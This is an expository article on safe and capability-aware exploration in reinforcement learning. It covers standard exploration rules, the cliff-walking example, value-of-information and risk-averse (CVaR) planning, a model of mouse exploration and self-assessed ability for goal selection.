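# Capability-aware and safe exploration in reinforcement learning

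## What exploration is and how it does harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting in an environment and receiving a number, the reward, after each action. The agent isn't told which action was right and has to find out by trying, so it must sometimes choose an action for what it may reveal as well as for the reward it seems likely to bring. This is called exploration, and its opposite, exploitation, is choosing whatever action looks best on present evidence.

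Exploration can cause damage. A robot arm that tries a new motion may hit the table, and a helicopter that tries a new manoeuvre may hit the ground. Safe exploration is learning in which every policy (the rule by which the agent acts) keeps harm within a stated limit, including the policies used before the final one. In capability-aware exploration, the agent's estimate of its probability of succeeding at an action, goal or task partly determines what it tries and how often. Going down a steep slope may be sensible for an expert skier but not for a beginner, even if both have the same information about the slope.

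"Capability-aware exploration" is a name for a concern shared by several lines of work, rather than an established field. These include work on choosing goals of suitable difficulty, staying inside regions known to be safe and knowing when to ask for help. Mainstream research on exploration is organized differently. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) sorts the methods it surveys into two main categories, one driven by uncertainty and one by intrinsic motivation (roughly, curiosity). Neither category is defined by what the agent is able to do or by how much harm a failed trial would do.

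### The learning loop

At each step the agent observes a state, picks an action, and receives a reward and a new state. The policy gives the action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The standard formal model is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's aim is to maximise the expected return, which is the discounted sum

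r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward under a given policy. The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Many tasks divide into episodes, such as single games or trips through a maze, after which the environment resets. Regret measures the return lost during learning. It is the sum, over all episodes, of the difference between the expected return of the best possible policy and that of the policy actually used.

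A can-collecting robot, a stock example in teaching, shows why an agent that never explores can stay with a poor policy. When its battery is low the robot can wait for people to bring it cans, or it can go and search. Say that waiting brings 1 can and searching brings 2, but that with probability 1 − β the battery dies during the search, and the robot then collects nothing and takes a penalty of 3 for having to be rescued. Looking one step ahead, searching is worth 2β − 3(1 − β), which beats waiting only if β is above 0.8. The robot does not know β. Suppose the true figure is 0.9, so that searching is the better choice, and suppose one of its first two searches ends in a rescue, which happens 18% of the time. Its estimate of β is now 0.5. A robot that always takes the action with the higher estimate will never search on a low battery again, and so will never collect the data that would correct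 the mistake. (β is also a capability estimate in miniature, since it is the probability that this robot, with this battery, gets through the task.)

The same thing happens on a larger scale in the ten-armed bandit, a task with a single state and ten actions, where each action gives a noisy reward around an unknown average. Over 2,000 randomly generated problems of 1,000 steps each, a purely greedy agent settled at a reward of about 1 per step, out of a possible 1.55 or so. It found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first samples of that action gave low rewards, and it never tried the action again. An agent that acted at random on 10% of steps did much better, but it can pick the best action at most 91% of the time because it keeps acting at random even after it has nothing left to learn.

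### The common exploration rules

The simplest exploration rule is ε-greedy. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, and with probability ε it picks an action uniformly at random. For a robot with continuous actions, such as torques, the usual counterpart is to add random noise to the chosen action. ε-greedy doesn't account for the agent's ability or for danger. When it picks at random, an action that has ended in disaster many times is as likely to be chosen as a harmless one.

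Boltzmann exploration picks each action with probability proportional to e^(Q(s, a)/τ), where Q(s, a) is the action's estimated value and the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. This steers the agent away from danger it has already met. At τ = 10, the agent picks an action valued 100 points below the best about once for every 22,000 times it picks the best. But the agent is protected only after the harm has lowered the action's estimated value, and the estimate for an untried action is just its starting value. The agent's ability affects its choices only indirectly. An action it performs badly earns little reward and becomes rare, but the agent does not separately record whether the action is worthless or whether it is just bad at it, and practice would help only in the second case.

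Optimism about uncertain actions is more deliberate. The upper-confidence-bound rule, UCB for short, picks the action with the largest

Q(a) + c√(ln t / N(a)),

where t is the number of steps so far, N(a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a, and c sets the strength of the bonus. Take c = 2 and 101 steps. An action tried 100 times with an average of 1.0 scores 1.43. An action tried once, with a result of 0.2, scores 4.5, so the agent tries it again. This is an efficient way to find good actions, and it is close to the reverse of caution. The same width of uncertainty that allows the second action to be worth 4.5 also allows it to be worth −4.1, and the rule looks only at the upper end. N(a) counts the agent's trials and says nothing about its skill.

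Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution over what the environment may be like, draws one possibility from it, and acts as if that possibility were true. The agent therefore tries each action with roughly the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. The size of a possible harm affects the choice only by changing that probability. If an action has a 5% chance of being the best available and a 95% chance of being ruinous, the agent takes it about one time in twenty, as it would if the 95% were a chance of a slightly worse result. The distribution usually describes the environment and has no separate term for the agent's competence.

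Novelty bonuses add an extra reward for unfamiliar situations. The bonus may shrink as the agent revisits a state, or it may be the error of a network that tries to predict what comes next. In random network distillation, one network learns to imitate the outputs of a fixed, randomly initialised network, and a large error marks a state that the agent has seldom seen. The method set a record on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are very rare. Hao and colleagues find that novelty bonuses help a great deal where rewards are sparse or delayed, but can hurt performance in ordinary environments by distracting the agent from the task. The bonuses also encourage the agent to enter hazards it has rarely visited, because those hazards are novel. Prediction error measures an agent's knowledge rather than its ability, so a robot can accurately predict that it is about to drop a cup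 and still be unable to hold on to it.

So a rule can help an agent avoid harm it has already suffered without helping it avoid harm it has not yet suffered. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, criticized ε-greedy and R-max, an algorithm that treats unexplored actions as if they were good, for making no attempt to avoid dangerous situations. Even a little prior knowledge often helps a great deal. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know almost nothing about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

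### The cliff

The standard small example of exploration doing harm is cliff walking, from Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook. The agent moves on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. It starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Every move gives a reward of −1. Stepping into the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start without ending the episode. The shortest route, 13 moves long, goes up one square, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal.

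On that route there are 11 states in which one of the four actions leads over the cliff: the ten squares directly above it, where the fatal action is "down", and the starting square, where it is "right". With ε = 0.1 the agent picks the fatal action in each of them with probability 0.1 ÷ 4, or 2.5%. The chance of getting past all 11 is 0.975¹¹, about 76%. So roughly 24% of episodes include a fall, even when the agent has known the best route for a long time and has nothing more to learn from the cliff. (This leaves out small detours, which change the figure very little.)

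Two classic algorithms respond to this in opposite ways. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate Q(s, a) a little towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

the reward plus the value of the best action in the next state s′. Sarsa, whose name spells out the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, moves it towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the agent really takes next, random ones included. The difference looks like a technicality. But Q-learning's estimates describe an agent that will behave perfectly from the next step on, and for such an agent the edge of the cliff is the right place to walk. Sarsa's estimates describe the agent as it is, one that slips on some of its steps. For that agent each edge square carries an expected loss of at least 2.5 points (2.5% of 100), or 25 over the ten squares, while a path through the upper rows costs only two to four extra moves.

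Q-learning therefore learns the edge path and Sarsa the longer one, and Sarsa gets a higher return during learning. A Q-learning agent on the edge falls about 0.32 times per episode, since it can fall again after going back to the start. It loses about 32 points to falls, 13 to the moves, and a few more to detours and repeated ground, so its average return is roughly −48. Sarsa's path takes up to 17 moves and still begins at the starting square, where one of the four actions leads over the cliff, so its return is in the low to mid −20s. Relative to the ideal return of −13, Q-learning's regret grows by about 35 points per episode and Sarsa's by roughly 10.

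Sarsa is modestly capability-aware. It has no explicit estimate of how reliably it will take the action with the highest estimated value, but its values account for this because they average over its exploratory actions. Raising ε therefore lowers the values of actions near the cliff edge. Like Q-learning, though, Sarsa learns about the cliff only by falling off it.

The timing of exploration matters as well as its amount. Suppose an agent on the cliff edge makes four random moves, returning to the edge after each one. It falls with probability 1 − 0.75⁴, about 68%. If it makes the four moves in a row, the probability is about 51%, because some moves take it away from the edge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* raises the opposite worry, that a bad exploration policy followed consistently over many steps may do more harm than random actions. The paper offers no experiment to support this possibility,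 but the cliff example makes it plausible. An agent that spends a whole episode acting on the hypothesis that there is a short cut along the bottom row will almost certainly fall. Whether persistence increases or reduces the harm seems to depend on whether the plan leads towards the hazard.

### A safe result and a safe process

If ε shrinks gradually to zero, Q-learning and Sarsa both end up on the edge path, which is then safe because the agent no longer takes random actions. A test of only the finished Q-learning policy, with exploration switched off, would record 13 moves and no falls. But over 500 episodes of walking the edge at ε = 0.1, the same agent would have fallen about 160 times, not counting the falls while it was finding the route.

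The 160 falls take some computing time in a simulation, but with one robot in a laboratory, all the damage occurs during learning. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments for safety problems, says that the agent should respect safety constraints during the initial learning period as well as in normal operation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still classes the problem as undesirable behaviour during training, and gives the example of a cleaning robot that tries out faster ways of mopping and puts the mop into an electrical outlet.

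The agent can also recover from falling off the cliff by going back to the start and carrying on, whereas some real mistakes are irreversible. The same reward measures both harm and success, with a fall losing 100 points and each move losing 1, and somebody had to choose the size of that penalty. Many later methods record harm separately from reward and limit how much of it the agent may cause.

In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed safe exploration alongside side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, and robustness to changed conditions, and called it arguably the most studied problem on the list. According to the paper, engineers at the time mostly hard-coded ways to avoid disasters. For example, a helicopter that is learning to fly might have a fixed routine that takes over near the ground and spins the propellers to gain height. This works when few things can go wrong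 and the designers know all of them beforehand. An agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation can fail in too many ways for anyone to list.

The research routes that the paper set out still map much of the subject:

- changing the objective so that rare disasters weigh more than they do in an average, for example by optimising the worst case or penalising variance;
- learning from demonstrations, so that the agent has less to discover for itself and can limit how far it strays from a known baseline;
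- exploring in simulation first and then acting more conservatively in the real world;
- letting the agent roam freely inside a region where even the worst action is recoverable, like a quadcopter high above the ground;
- allowing only those actions from which a trusted policy could recover;
- checking doubtful actions with a person.

According to the paper, the difficulty lies in the last of these. An agent may explore too often or too fast for people to check each step, so it must judge well which of its own actions are risky. To do this, it needs knowledge of itself as much as knowledge of the world. The paper also noted that researchers had not yet tried the risk-sensitive objectives with deep neural networks, and it recommended building a varied suite of toy environments with pitfalls that a clever agent could predict. *AI Safety Gridworlds* was an early attempt at a suite of this general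 kind.

### Exploration across episodes and within one

In the cliff example, the training algorithm does the exploring. It forces a random action whether or not the action helps in the current episode, and the benefit comes later, when more data has produced a better policy. This is exploration across episodes. A policy can also explore within an episode, because finding something out early helps it score later in the same episode. OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained to play the video game *Dota 2*, did this. Its training varied conditions from one game to the next, including the health of a powerful monster, and the agents learned to go and check the monster's health. The ordinary reward is enough to encourage this behaviour. Exploration across episodes needs a separate incentive or rule, so it can reduce the reward in the current episode, as in the extreme case of crashing a car to collect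 data about crashes.

In his essay "Exploring safe exploration", Evan Hubinger used this distinction to argue about what safe exploration is for. He objected to the common description, that the agent should make no mistakes even by accident, because "accident" is hard to define. If it means any failure the designers didn't intend, it covers most of AI safety. If it means a failure judged by the agent's own goals, avoiding accidents is just competence. If it means anything the training objective scores badly, it includes every failure to generalise. He proposed defining the problem as improving exploration across episodes, in particular so that exploring loses less of the reward the agent is meant to earn.

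Rohin Shah replied that existing methods take the designers' point of view, and that this makes sense for them. People who train a self-driving car want no collisions at any stage, and they can use their knowledge of what a collision is to guide training. Benchmarks can then count violations over all of training. I doubt the choice of definition changes much for a system like the cliff walker, since every fall on the learned edge path comes from the algorithm's random actions, and a count of falls measures the same thing under either definition.

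The choice matters more when the policy itself has learned to explore. With ε-greedy, a designer can ask separately whether the policy is safe without random actions and whether the environment tolerates them. A policy trained with a bonus for novelty or varied behaviour can't be divided this way, because one learned rule both explores and exploits. Hubinger also worried that such policies may explore in the service of whatever goal they have picked up. Suppose an agent trains in mazes where a green arrow marks the exit, and learns to seek the arrow. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else, it may search competently for the arrow and never test whether it was meant to find the exit. Exploration would then have made the agent more capable without making its goal more accurate. Shah replied that an agent with explicit uncertainty about its objective would have a reason to explore what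 that objective is. Hubinger accepted this in principle but thought it unclear how to build such an agent or check that one had been built, and neither argument was based on an experiment.

A researcher who had worked on Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of environments for this problem, objected to the distinction itself, arguing that episodes are a convenience of present training methods and that people learn without them. If future systems learn continuously, with no resets, the two kinds of exploration may merge. The researcher also expected the line between accidents and acceptable behaviour to blur. A robot arm that crashes into a table has plainly had an accident, but designers also want it to avoid motions that wear out its joints. Hubinger agreed that he had perhaps distinguished the two kinds of exploration too sharply, but he kept one part of the distinction. Even without episodes, one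 can ask whether the training objective itself rewards a given piece of exploration or whether something outside the objective has to force it.

Another reply removed the boundary altogether by treating the whole sequence of episodes as a single decision process and judging the learner by its total regret. If catastrophes are possible and large enough to dominate the total, a learner with low regret must be safe, so safe exploration becomes part of learning well. In the cliff example, this criterion correctly ranks Sarsa above Q-learning. But it relies on the reward reflecting how bad a catastrophe is. It also leaves the practical problem unsolved, because a learner in such an environment can keep its regret low only if it can tell that an action is disastrous before taking it.

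## Weighing what a trial teaches against what it may cost

An agent rarely knows in advance that an action is disastrous, but it can estimate the probability and weigh the expected harm against the value of finding out. This value of information is the agent's expected return if it learns a fact before choosing, minus its expected return if it chooses without knowing that fact. If the agent would make the same choice whatever it learned, the information has no value to it, although a novelty bonus would still reward it for a surprising answer.

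### The jumping robot

Suppose a delivery robot has a fixed number of trips left. Each trip by the safe route earns a reward of 5. The robot could instead jump a gap, which earns 8 if it is able to make the jump and −20 if it isn't. One attempt shows whether it is able, because a robot that clears the gap once will always clear it. The robot's capability estimate, the probability it assigns to being able to make the jump, is 0.7. The example takes this estimate as given.

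With one trip left, the robot should take the safe route, which is worth 5. The jump is worth 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 20 = −0.4, which is 5.4 less. With more trips left, a successful jump also raises the value of every later trip from 5 to 8. If a mechanic can repair any damage before the next trip, a fall doesn't affect later trips, so each later trip adds 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 to the value of trying the jump. Two later trips add 4.2, which is less than the 5.4 given up, but three add 6.3, which is more. The robot should therefore try the jump if at least 4 trips remain, including the current one.

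Now suppose a fall destroys the robot. Each later trip still brings an extra 3 with probability 0.7, but with probability 0.3 the robot loses the 5 it would have earned. The expected net gain per later trip is 2.1 − 1.5 = 0.6. Nine later trips add 5.4, which only offsets the expected loss from the trial, so trying is worthwhile when at least 11 trips remain, including the trial.

At a belief of 0.6, the same sum for a later trip is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.2. If a fall is fatal, a longer future makes the jump less attractive because the robot has more to lose, so the jump is never worth trying at this belief. The sum is zero at a belief of 5/8, or 0.625, and a longer future favors the jump only above that value. If the damage is repairable, a robot at 0.6 should still try the jump when it has at least 6 trips left.

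The expected totals for n remaining trips, if the robot jumps at once and then does whatever the result recommends, are these:

| Trips left | Safe route (5n) | Belief 0.7, repairable (7.1n − 7.5) | Belief 0.7, fatal (5.6n − 6) | Belief 0.6, fatal (4.8n − 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −3.2 |
| 3 | 15 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 20 | 20.9 | 16.4 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 50 | 63.5 | 50 | 40 |
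| 11 | 55 | 70.6 | 55.6 | 44.8 |
| 20 | 100 | 134.5 | 106 | 88 |

The last row also shows the effect of overconfidence. Suppose the robot has 20 trips left, a fall is fatal, and it estimates its chance of making the jump at 0.7 when the correct figure is 0.6. It calculates that the jump is worth 106 and the safe route 100, so it jumps. At the correct probability, the jump is worth only 0.6 × 160 − 0.4 × 20 = 88, so the robot loses 12 on average even though its planning was sound. If the damage can be repaired, the same error changes its decision only when it has four or five trips left, and the loss is at most 2.8. Accurate self-assessment therefore matters much more when mistakes are irreversible, though how well real agents assess themselves has to be measured.

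What would it be worth to find out safely, for instance by practising on a gap of the same width with a mat underneath? At a belief of 0.6, a robot that knows the answer before its first trip jumps for 160 if it is able and collects 100 by the safe route if it isn't:

0.6 × 160 + 0.4 × 100 = 136.

Without the test, the robot would take the safe 100, so the test is worth up to 36. At a belief of 0.7, the expected return with the test is 142, against 106 for jumping untested, so the test is again worth 36. In the first case the test reveals a jump the robot would have passed up, and in the second it prevents a fatal fall. A less reliable test is worth less. If the practice gap gives the right answer nine times in ten, a robot at 0.6 that jumps only after passing can expect 0.54 × 160 − 0.04 × 20 + 0.42 × 100 = 127.6, so the test is worth 27.6.

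The perfect test is worth at most 40, at a belief of two thirds, where the robot is indifferent between jumping and not jumping. At a belief of 0.95 it is worth only 6. A confident robot sees little reason to test itself, which is a problem if its confidence is misplaced. A robot that believes 0.7 when 0.6 is right values the test at only 36, although the test would raise its expected value by 48, from 88 to 136.

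### Beliefs as part of the state

The same reasoning works for any environment whose rules the agent doesn't know, if the agent treats its own beliefs as part of the situation it is in. The usual formal model is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. As Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, the agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible transition functions T, where T gives the probability of each next state. After a history h of states and actions it updates by Bayes' rule,

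P(T | h) ∝ P(h | T) P(T | h₀),

where h₀ is the empty history. The new state is the pair (s, h), the physical state together with everything seen so far. The probability of moving to the next pair is the average of T(s, a, s′) over the agent's current beliefs, and the rewards stay as they were. The result is an ordinary decision process, only much larger, and an optimal plan for it is called Bayes-optimal.

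For the jumping robot the enlarged state is the number of trips left and the belief. Write V(n, b) for the best expected total. Then V(n, 0.7) is the larger of

5 + V(n − 1, 0.7) and 0.7 × (8 + 8(n − 1)) + 0.3 × (−20 + F),

where F, the value of what remains after a fall, is 5(n − 1) if the damage is repairable and 0 if it is fatal. The change of belief from 0.7 to 1 or 0 is simply one of the consequences of jumping, and the plan takes it into account like any other consequence. No separate bonus for exploring is necessary. Posterior sampling would jump 70% of the time, even on the last trip and even when a fall is fatal, and a purely optimistic rule would always jump.

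This kind of planning can also lead an agent to stop exploring. The can-collecting robot described earlier searched twice on a low battery, needed rescue once, and never searched again. If it initially considered all values of β equally likely, there is now about a 10% chance that searching is the better choice. One more search would lose an average of 1.5 cans compared with waiting. Even knowing β exactly would gain only 0.036 cans each later time the battery is low, so another search can't make up for that loss unless the battery will be low at least 42 more times. If the robot's future is shorter than that, it was right to stop searching even though its greedy estimate of β was wrong.

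Control engineers faced the same problem before reinforcement learning was a named field. In 1960 Alexander Feldbaum described controllers that must both steer an unfamiliar system and probe it. He showed that dynamic programming (working backwards from the last step) gives the best compromise in principle, but there are usually too many possible histories to compute it. With two actions and two possible results at each step, there are over a million histories after ten steps. Practical methods therefore search only some of the possible futures, or replace the exact value of information with a rougher bonus.

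When an agent plans from a prior, errors in the prior carry over into its plans. If the prior rules out a disaster, the agent will plan as though the disaster were impossible, and more computing power won't correct the error.

### Attending to the worst outcomes

Everything so far has used averages, and an average may be a poor guide where one of the outcomes is the loss of the robot. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over only the worst part of the distribution. A level α between 0 and 1 sets how large a part. For a return Z with cumulative distribution F, Rigter and colleagues define the value at risk as the return that marks off the worst fraction α,

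VaR_α(Z) = min{z : F(z) ≥ α},

and CVaR as the average of these values up to α,

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_γ(Z) dγ.

At α = 1 this is the ordinary expected value. The smaller α is, the more the bad outcomes count.

Take the robot with 20 trips left, a belief of 0.7 and a fatal fall. Jumping brings 160 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. At α = 0.5 the worst half consists of all the falls and 0.2 of the successes, so

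CVaR = (0.3 × (−20) + 0.2 × 160) ÷ 0.5 = 52.

The safe route brings 100 for certain, so its CVaR is also 100, and the robot stays on the ground. For any α of 0.3 or more, the jump's CVaR is 160 − 54/α, which exceeds 100 only when α is above 0.9, so even mild caution rules out the jump. If the damage is repairable, a fall still leaves a total of 75, the jump's CVaR at α = 0.5 is 109, and the robot jumps.

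A robot that is cautious in this way can still have reason to test its ability. At α = 0.5, the robot that refuses the fatal jump would give up as much as 24 for the harmless test, since its CVaR with the test is (0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 160) ÷ 0.5 = 124. At α = 0.3 or below, it would give up nothing, because CVaR then counts only cases in which the robot fails the test and takes the safe route, as it would have done without the test.

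CVaR can also be read as the expected value when an adversary may raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of up to 1/α. At α = 0.75, the adversary can raise the chance of a fall from 0.3 to 0.4. The jump is then worth 88, the same as for a risk-neutral robot that believes its chance of success is 0.6. Someone who saw only that the robot refused to jump couldn't tell whether it disliked risk or doubted its ability.

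Risk can come from model uncertainty, which data reduces, or from chance, which remains even when the odds are known exactly. In an example from Rigter and colleagues, an automated taxi faces both, because the day's traffic is unknown at first and because the taxi will sometimes hit a run of red lights anyway. They apply CVaR to the total return of the Bayes-adaptive process and prove that this guards against both kinds of risk. They treat the problem as a game against an adversary that can make bad outcomes more likely by a combined factor of at most 1/α. At α = 0.25, for example, the adversary could double the probability of a bad model and also double the probability of bad luck within that model. They solve the game approximately with a tree search, and report that their method clearly outperformed the baselines in two test domains.

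*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases an agent's caution on its uncertainty about the model. The cautious value estimate lies below the ordinary one and converges to it as data accumulates. In its bandit setting, where the agent chooses among actions whose rewards depend on observed features, the paper proves that ordinary regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The agent therefore becomes less cautious as it learns and ends up indifferent to risk. Whether that is desirable depends on what can still happen by chance. Someone who minds a rare crash will usually mind it just as much after learning its exact probability.

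### Mice and an unfamiliar object

*Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen and Dayan, 2025) combines these ingredients into a model of how mice explore. All its behavioural data come from an experiment in *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction* (Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues, 2022).

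In that experiment, each mouse first spent two days getting used to an empty 60 cm square arena. The experimenters then fixed an object, usually toy building blocks, near one corner and let the mouse explore for 25 minutes a day over at least four days. The object did nothing, and the arena held no food or danger. An overhead camera and tracking software followed the mouse's nose, ears and base of the tail. Akiti and colleagues counted a bout whenever the nose or tail came within 7 cm of the object's centre. A bout was cautious if the tail stayed behind the nose throughout, and confident if the mouse exposed its tail to the object. The 26 mice that Shen and Dayan modelled included 17 that had undergone sham surgery as controls for another part of the experiment.

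In the first ten minutes, all 26 mice kept their tails behind them as they approached the object. After that, some soon began to expose their tails, while others never did in any session. The differences between mice were stable, with a correlation of 0.87 between the time a mouse spent near the object on the first day and on the second. Time spent in the same corner before the object was placed there did not predict these differences. Mice that already knew the object from their home cages also began cautiously, but quickly switched to approaching with their tails exposed.

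Shen and Dayan sorted the mice into three groups. Twelve "brave" mice (eleven elsewhere in the paper) switched to confident visits, made many of them, and later spent less time at the object. Five "intermediate" mice switched but didn't taper off. Nine "timid" mice never switched but kept making cautious visits at a lower rate.

The simulated mouse can stay in a safe "nest", which stands for the rest of the arena, or visit the object cautiously or confidently for two, three or four steps. A confident visit yields more information per step but makes escape less likely if a predator notices the mouse. There was no predator, so the danger exists only in the simulated mouse's beliefs.

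Those beliefs are the hazard prior. The probability of detection by step τ of a visit is

h_τ = h_{τ−1} + (1 − h_{τ−1}) θ_τ,

with θ₁ = 0, so it can only rise the longer the mouse stays. Each later θ has its own prior with a mean and a spread, and every step that passes without detection lowers the estimate. The spread decides how fast. Take two mice that both begin with a θ of 30% (these numbers are only an illustration). If the first gives its prior the weight of a single observation, ten safe visits bring the estimate down to about 3%. If the second gives its prior the weight of a hundred observations, the same ten visits bring it down to 27%.

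A separate reward draws the mouse to the object. Working out the full value of information would have taken too much computation, so Shen and Dayan used a pool of exploration bonus instead. Visits drain the pool, confident ones faster, and it refills while the mouse is away, as if the mouse forgot what it had found or expected the object to change. They modeled risk aversion with a nested form of CVaR, which they chose because it is easier to compute. It applies the adversary's distortion at every step rather than once to the total.

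They fitted the model to each mouse separately by simulation, keeping the parameter values that best reproduced its phase changes, visit lengths and visit frequencies. The fitted hazard for a two-step visit was similar in all the groups, consistent with every mouse's cautious start. Brave mice had priors that rose gently for longer visits and changed readily with evidence, while timid mice had priors that rose steeply and changed little with evidence. Brave mice also had a higher α than timid mice, meaning they were less risk-averse.

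The timid mice's trouble follows from how their beliefs are structured. A safe two-step visit is evidence about θ₂ only. Suppose a mouse puts θ₂ at 10% and θ₃ at 30%, which gives a three-step visit a 37% risk of detection. However many short visits the mouse survives, its estimate of that risk can't fall below 30%, because only longer visits would lower θ₃ and the mouse considers them too dangerous. Meanwhile the exploration bonus runs down. By the time the mouse's prior has started to become less pessimistic, the mouse has too little reason to approach the object, and it returns only for brief, cautious visits as the bonus refills. Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring. On their account even the most timid mouse would eventually become confident, because it gathers only evidence of safety, but this might take very long and the experiment ended too soon to tell.

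Akiti and colleagues had arrived at a similar trap with a much simpler model, without planning. In their model, a mouse gives a new object a default threat value, based on how physically striking it is, and corrects the value through experience. If the predicted threat crosses a threshold, the mouse stays away and so never learns that nothing happens. In their experiments, mice with larger dopamine responses in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, spent less time at the object, and mice in which the experimenters had destroyed the dopamine neurons leading there made more confident approaches. Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, later linked the same dopamine input to avoidance in mice that met a moving object while pursuing rewards. Two very different models produce the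 trap, which is some reason to take it seriously, but neither modelling group followed a timid mouse long enough to see whether it ever escaped.

### Pessimism or risk aversion

The weak point of the fit is an ambiguity also seen with the jumping robot. Shen and Dayan could explain a cautious mouse by either a pessimistic prior with mild risk aversion or a less pessimistic prior with strong risk aversion. When they fixed α at 1, which removes risk aversion, differences in the priors alone fitted the whole range of behaviour equally well. When they gave all the mice the same prior, however, differences in α couldn't reproduce the various visit lengths. The data therefore support differences in belief but leave open whether the mice also differ in risk aversion. Mice that already knew the object also had a higher fitted α than the brave mice that didn't. This is odd if α is a lasting trait,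 and it suggests that the fitted α reflected differences in what the mice expected.

eLife, which published the paper, also printed the reviews and the authors' replies. One reviewer made the point about ambiguity and asked for more careful claims, and Shen and Dayan changed the abstract to call the brave mice only "potentially more risk neutral". Another objected that the behaviour is so simple that many models could account for it, that nothing in the experiment pins down the internal states, and that the model is therefore only a hypothesis. The authors conceded that they couldn't tell whether mice plan in this way or follow ready-made habits that give the same result. On rival models they replied that they knew of no others for risk-sensitive exploration, and that Akiti and colleagues' model doesn't cover the length and frequency of visits. This leaves the objection largely standing,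 since a lack of competitors is weak evidence for a model with nine fitted parameters per mouse.

The same reviewer doubted that the mice took the arena to be harmless. Shen and Dayan answered that the mice spent much less time in the centre once the object was there, which suggests that the object caused the change. They added that Akiti and colleagues reported no extreme reactions such as freezing. A third reviewer was mostly favourable, but noted that reducing behaviour to a few phases may not work in more complex surroundings.

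The same measure of caution also changes with hunger. In *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, nine hungry mice spent longer with a new object than eight sated ones and exposed their tails for more of that time, but didn't approach significantly more often. Hunger might make what they could find more valuable, the danger seem smaller or the risk more acceptable, and we can't tell which from posture alone.

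Experience could in principle separate pessimism from risk aversion, because safe visits weaken a pessimistic prior, while risk aversion persists after the mouse has learned the odds. The first reviewer asked whether some environment would reveal this difference. Shen and Dayan had expected their own data to reveal it as the object became familiar, but the data did not. They explain that it is hard to prove to an animal that a place will stay as it is, and they think separating the two would take a series of different environments.

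## Estimating one's own abilities and choosing goals near their limit

Unlike the jumping robot, a real agent has to estimate its abilities from its own successes and failures, and the estimate goes out of date as the agent learns. The estimate can also guide practice. An agent learns little from goals it always reaches and has no successes to learn from on goals it never reaches, so most methods choose goals it reaches only some of the time.

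### Measures of ability

The simplest measure is a success rate for each goal. If the agent has reached goal g on S attempts and failed on F, a common estimate is

p̂(g) = (S + 1) / (S + F + 2).

The extra 1 and 2 come from treating all success probabilities as equally likely before the first attempt, so that a single success gives an estimate of 2/3 instead of 1. The agent's full belief about its success probability is a Beta distribution, whose width measures the agent's remaining uncertainty. The standard deviation is 0.18 after 3 successes in 4 attempts and 0.04 after 75 in 100.

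A separate tally for every goal is no use to a robot that never faces exactly the same goal twice. Such a robot can use a goal-conditioned policy, a single policy π(a | s, g) that takes the goal as an input along with the state. Reachability is then the probability

R(s, g) = P(the agent reaches g within T steps, starting from s and following π(· | ·, g)),

which a neural network can learn to predict for goals that the robot has never tried. It depends on the policy as well as the surroundings. The next room may be two metres away and still have a reachability near zero for a robot that can't turn a door handle.

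Learning progress measures how fast an ability is changing. One simple version compares the success rate over recent attempts with the rate over an earlier batch:

LP(g) = |p̂_recent(g) − p̂_earlier(g)|.

A goal whose success rate rises from 30% to 50% has a learning progress of 0.2, while goals stuck at 2% or 98% score zero. Predicting a coin toss also scores zero, because the success rate stays at 50% however long the agent practises. An agent that chose goals only for their intermediate success rates would keep choosing the coin toss. The drawback of learning progress is that its estimates are noisy. With 20 attempts in each batch and a success rate near 50%, the difference between two batches has a standard error of about 0.16, so chance can easily hide a real gain of 0.1.

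Empowerment doesn't refer to any particular goal. It measures how much the agent's choice of action determines what happens next:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

Here A is the action or sequence of actions, S′ is the resulting state, and H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. The difference I is the mutual information between action and outcome, and the maximum is taken over all probability distributions over the available actions. A light switch with two positions gives 1 bit of control, and a dimmer with eight distinct levels gives 3. A dial that sets the brightness at random gives none, although it produces as much variety as the dimmer. A novelty bonus could therefore keep an agent turning the random dial, while an empowerment reward would give it no reason to.

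Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) drew the comparison of switch and dials in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* and tested whether people make the same distinction. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that turned a star placed in a slot into another star. The first machine always produced a star of the same size, the second produced a star whose size depended on the size of the slot, and the third produced a star of random size. Choosing among the three slot sizes therefore gives 1.58 bits of control over the second machine and none over the other two.

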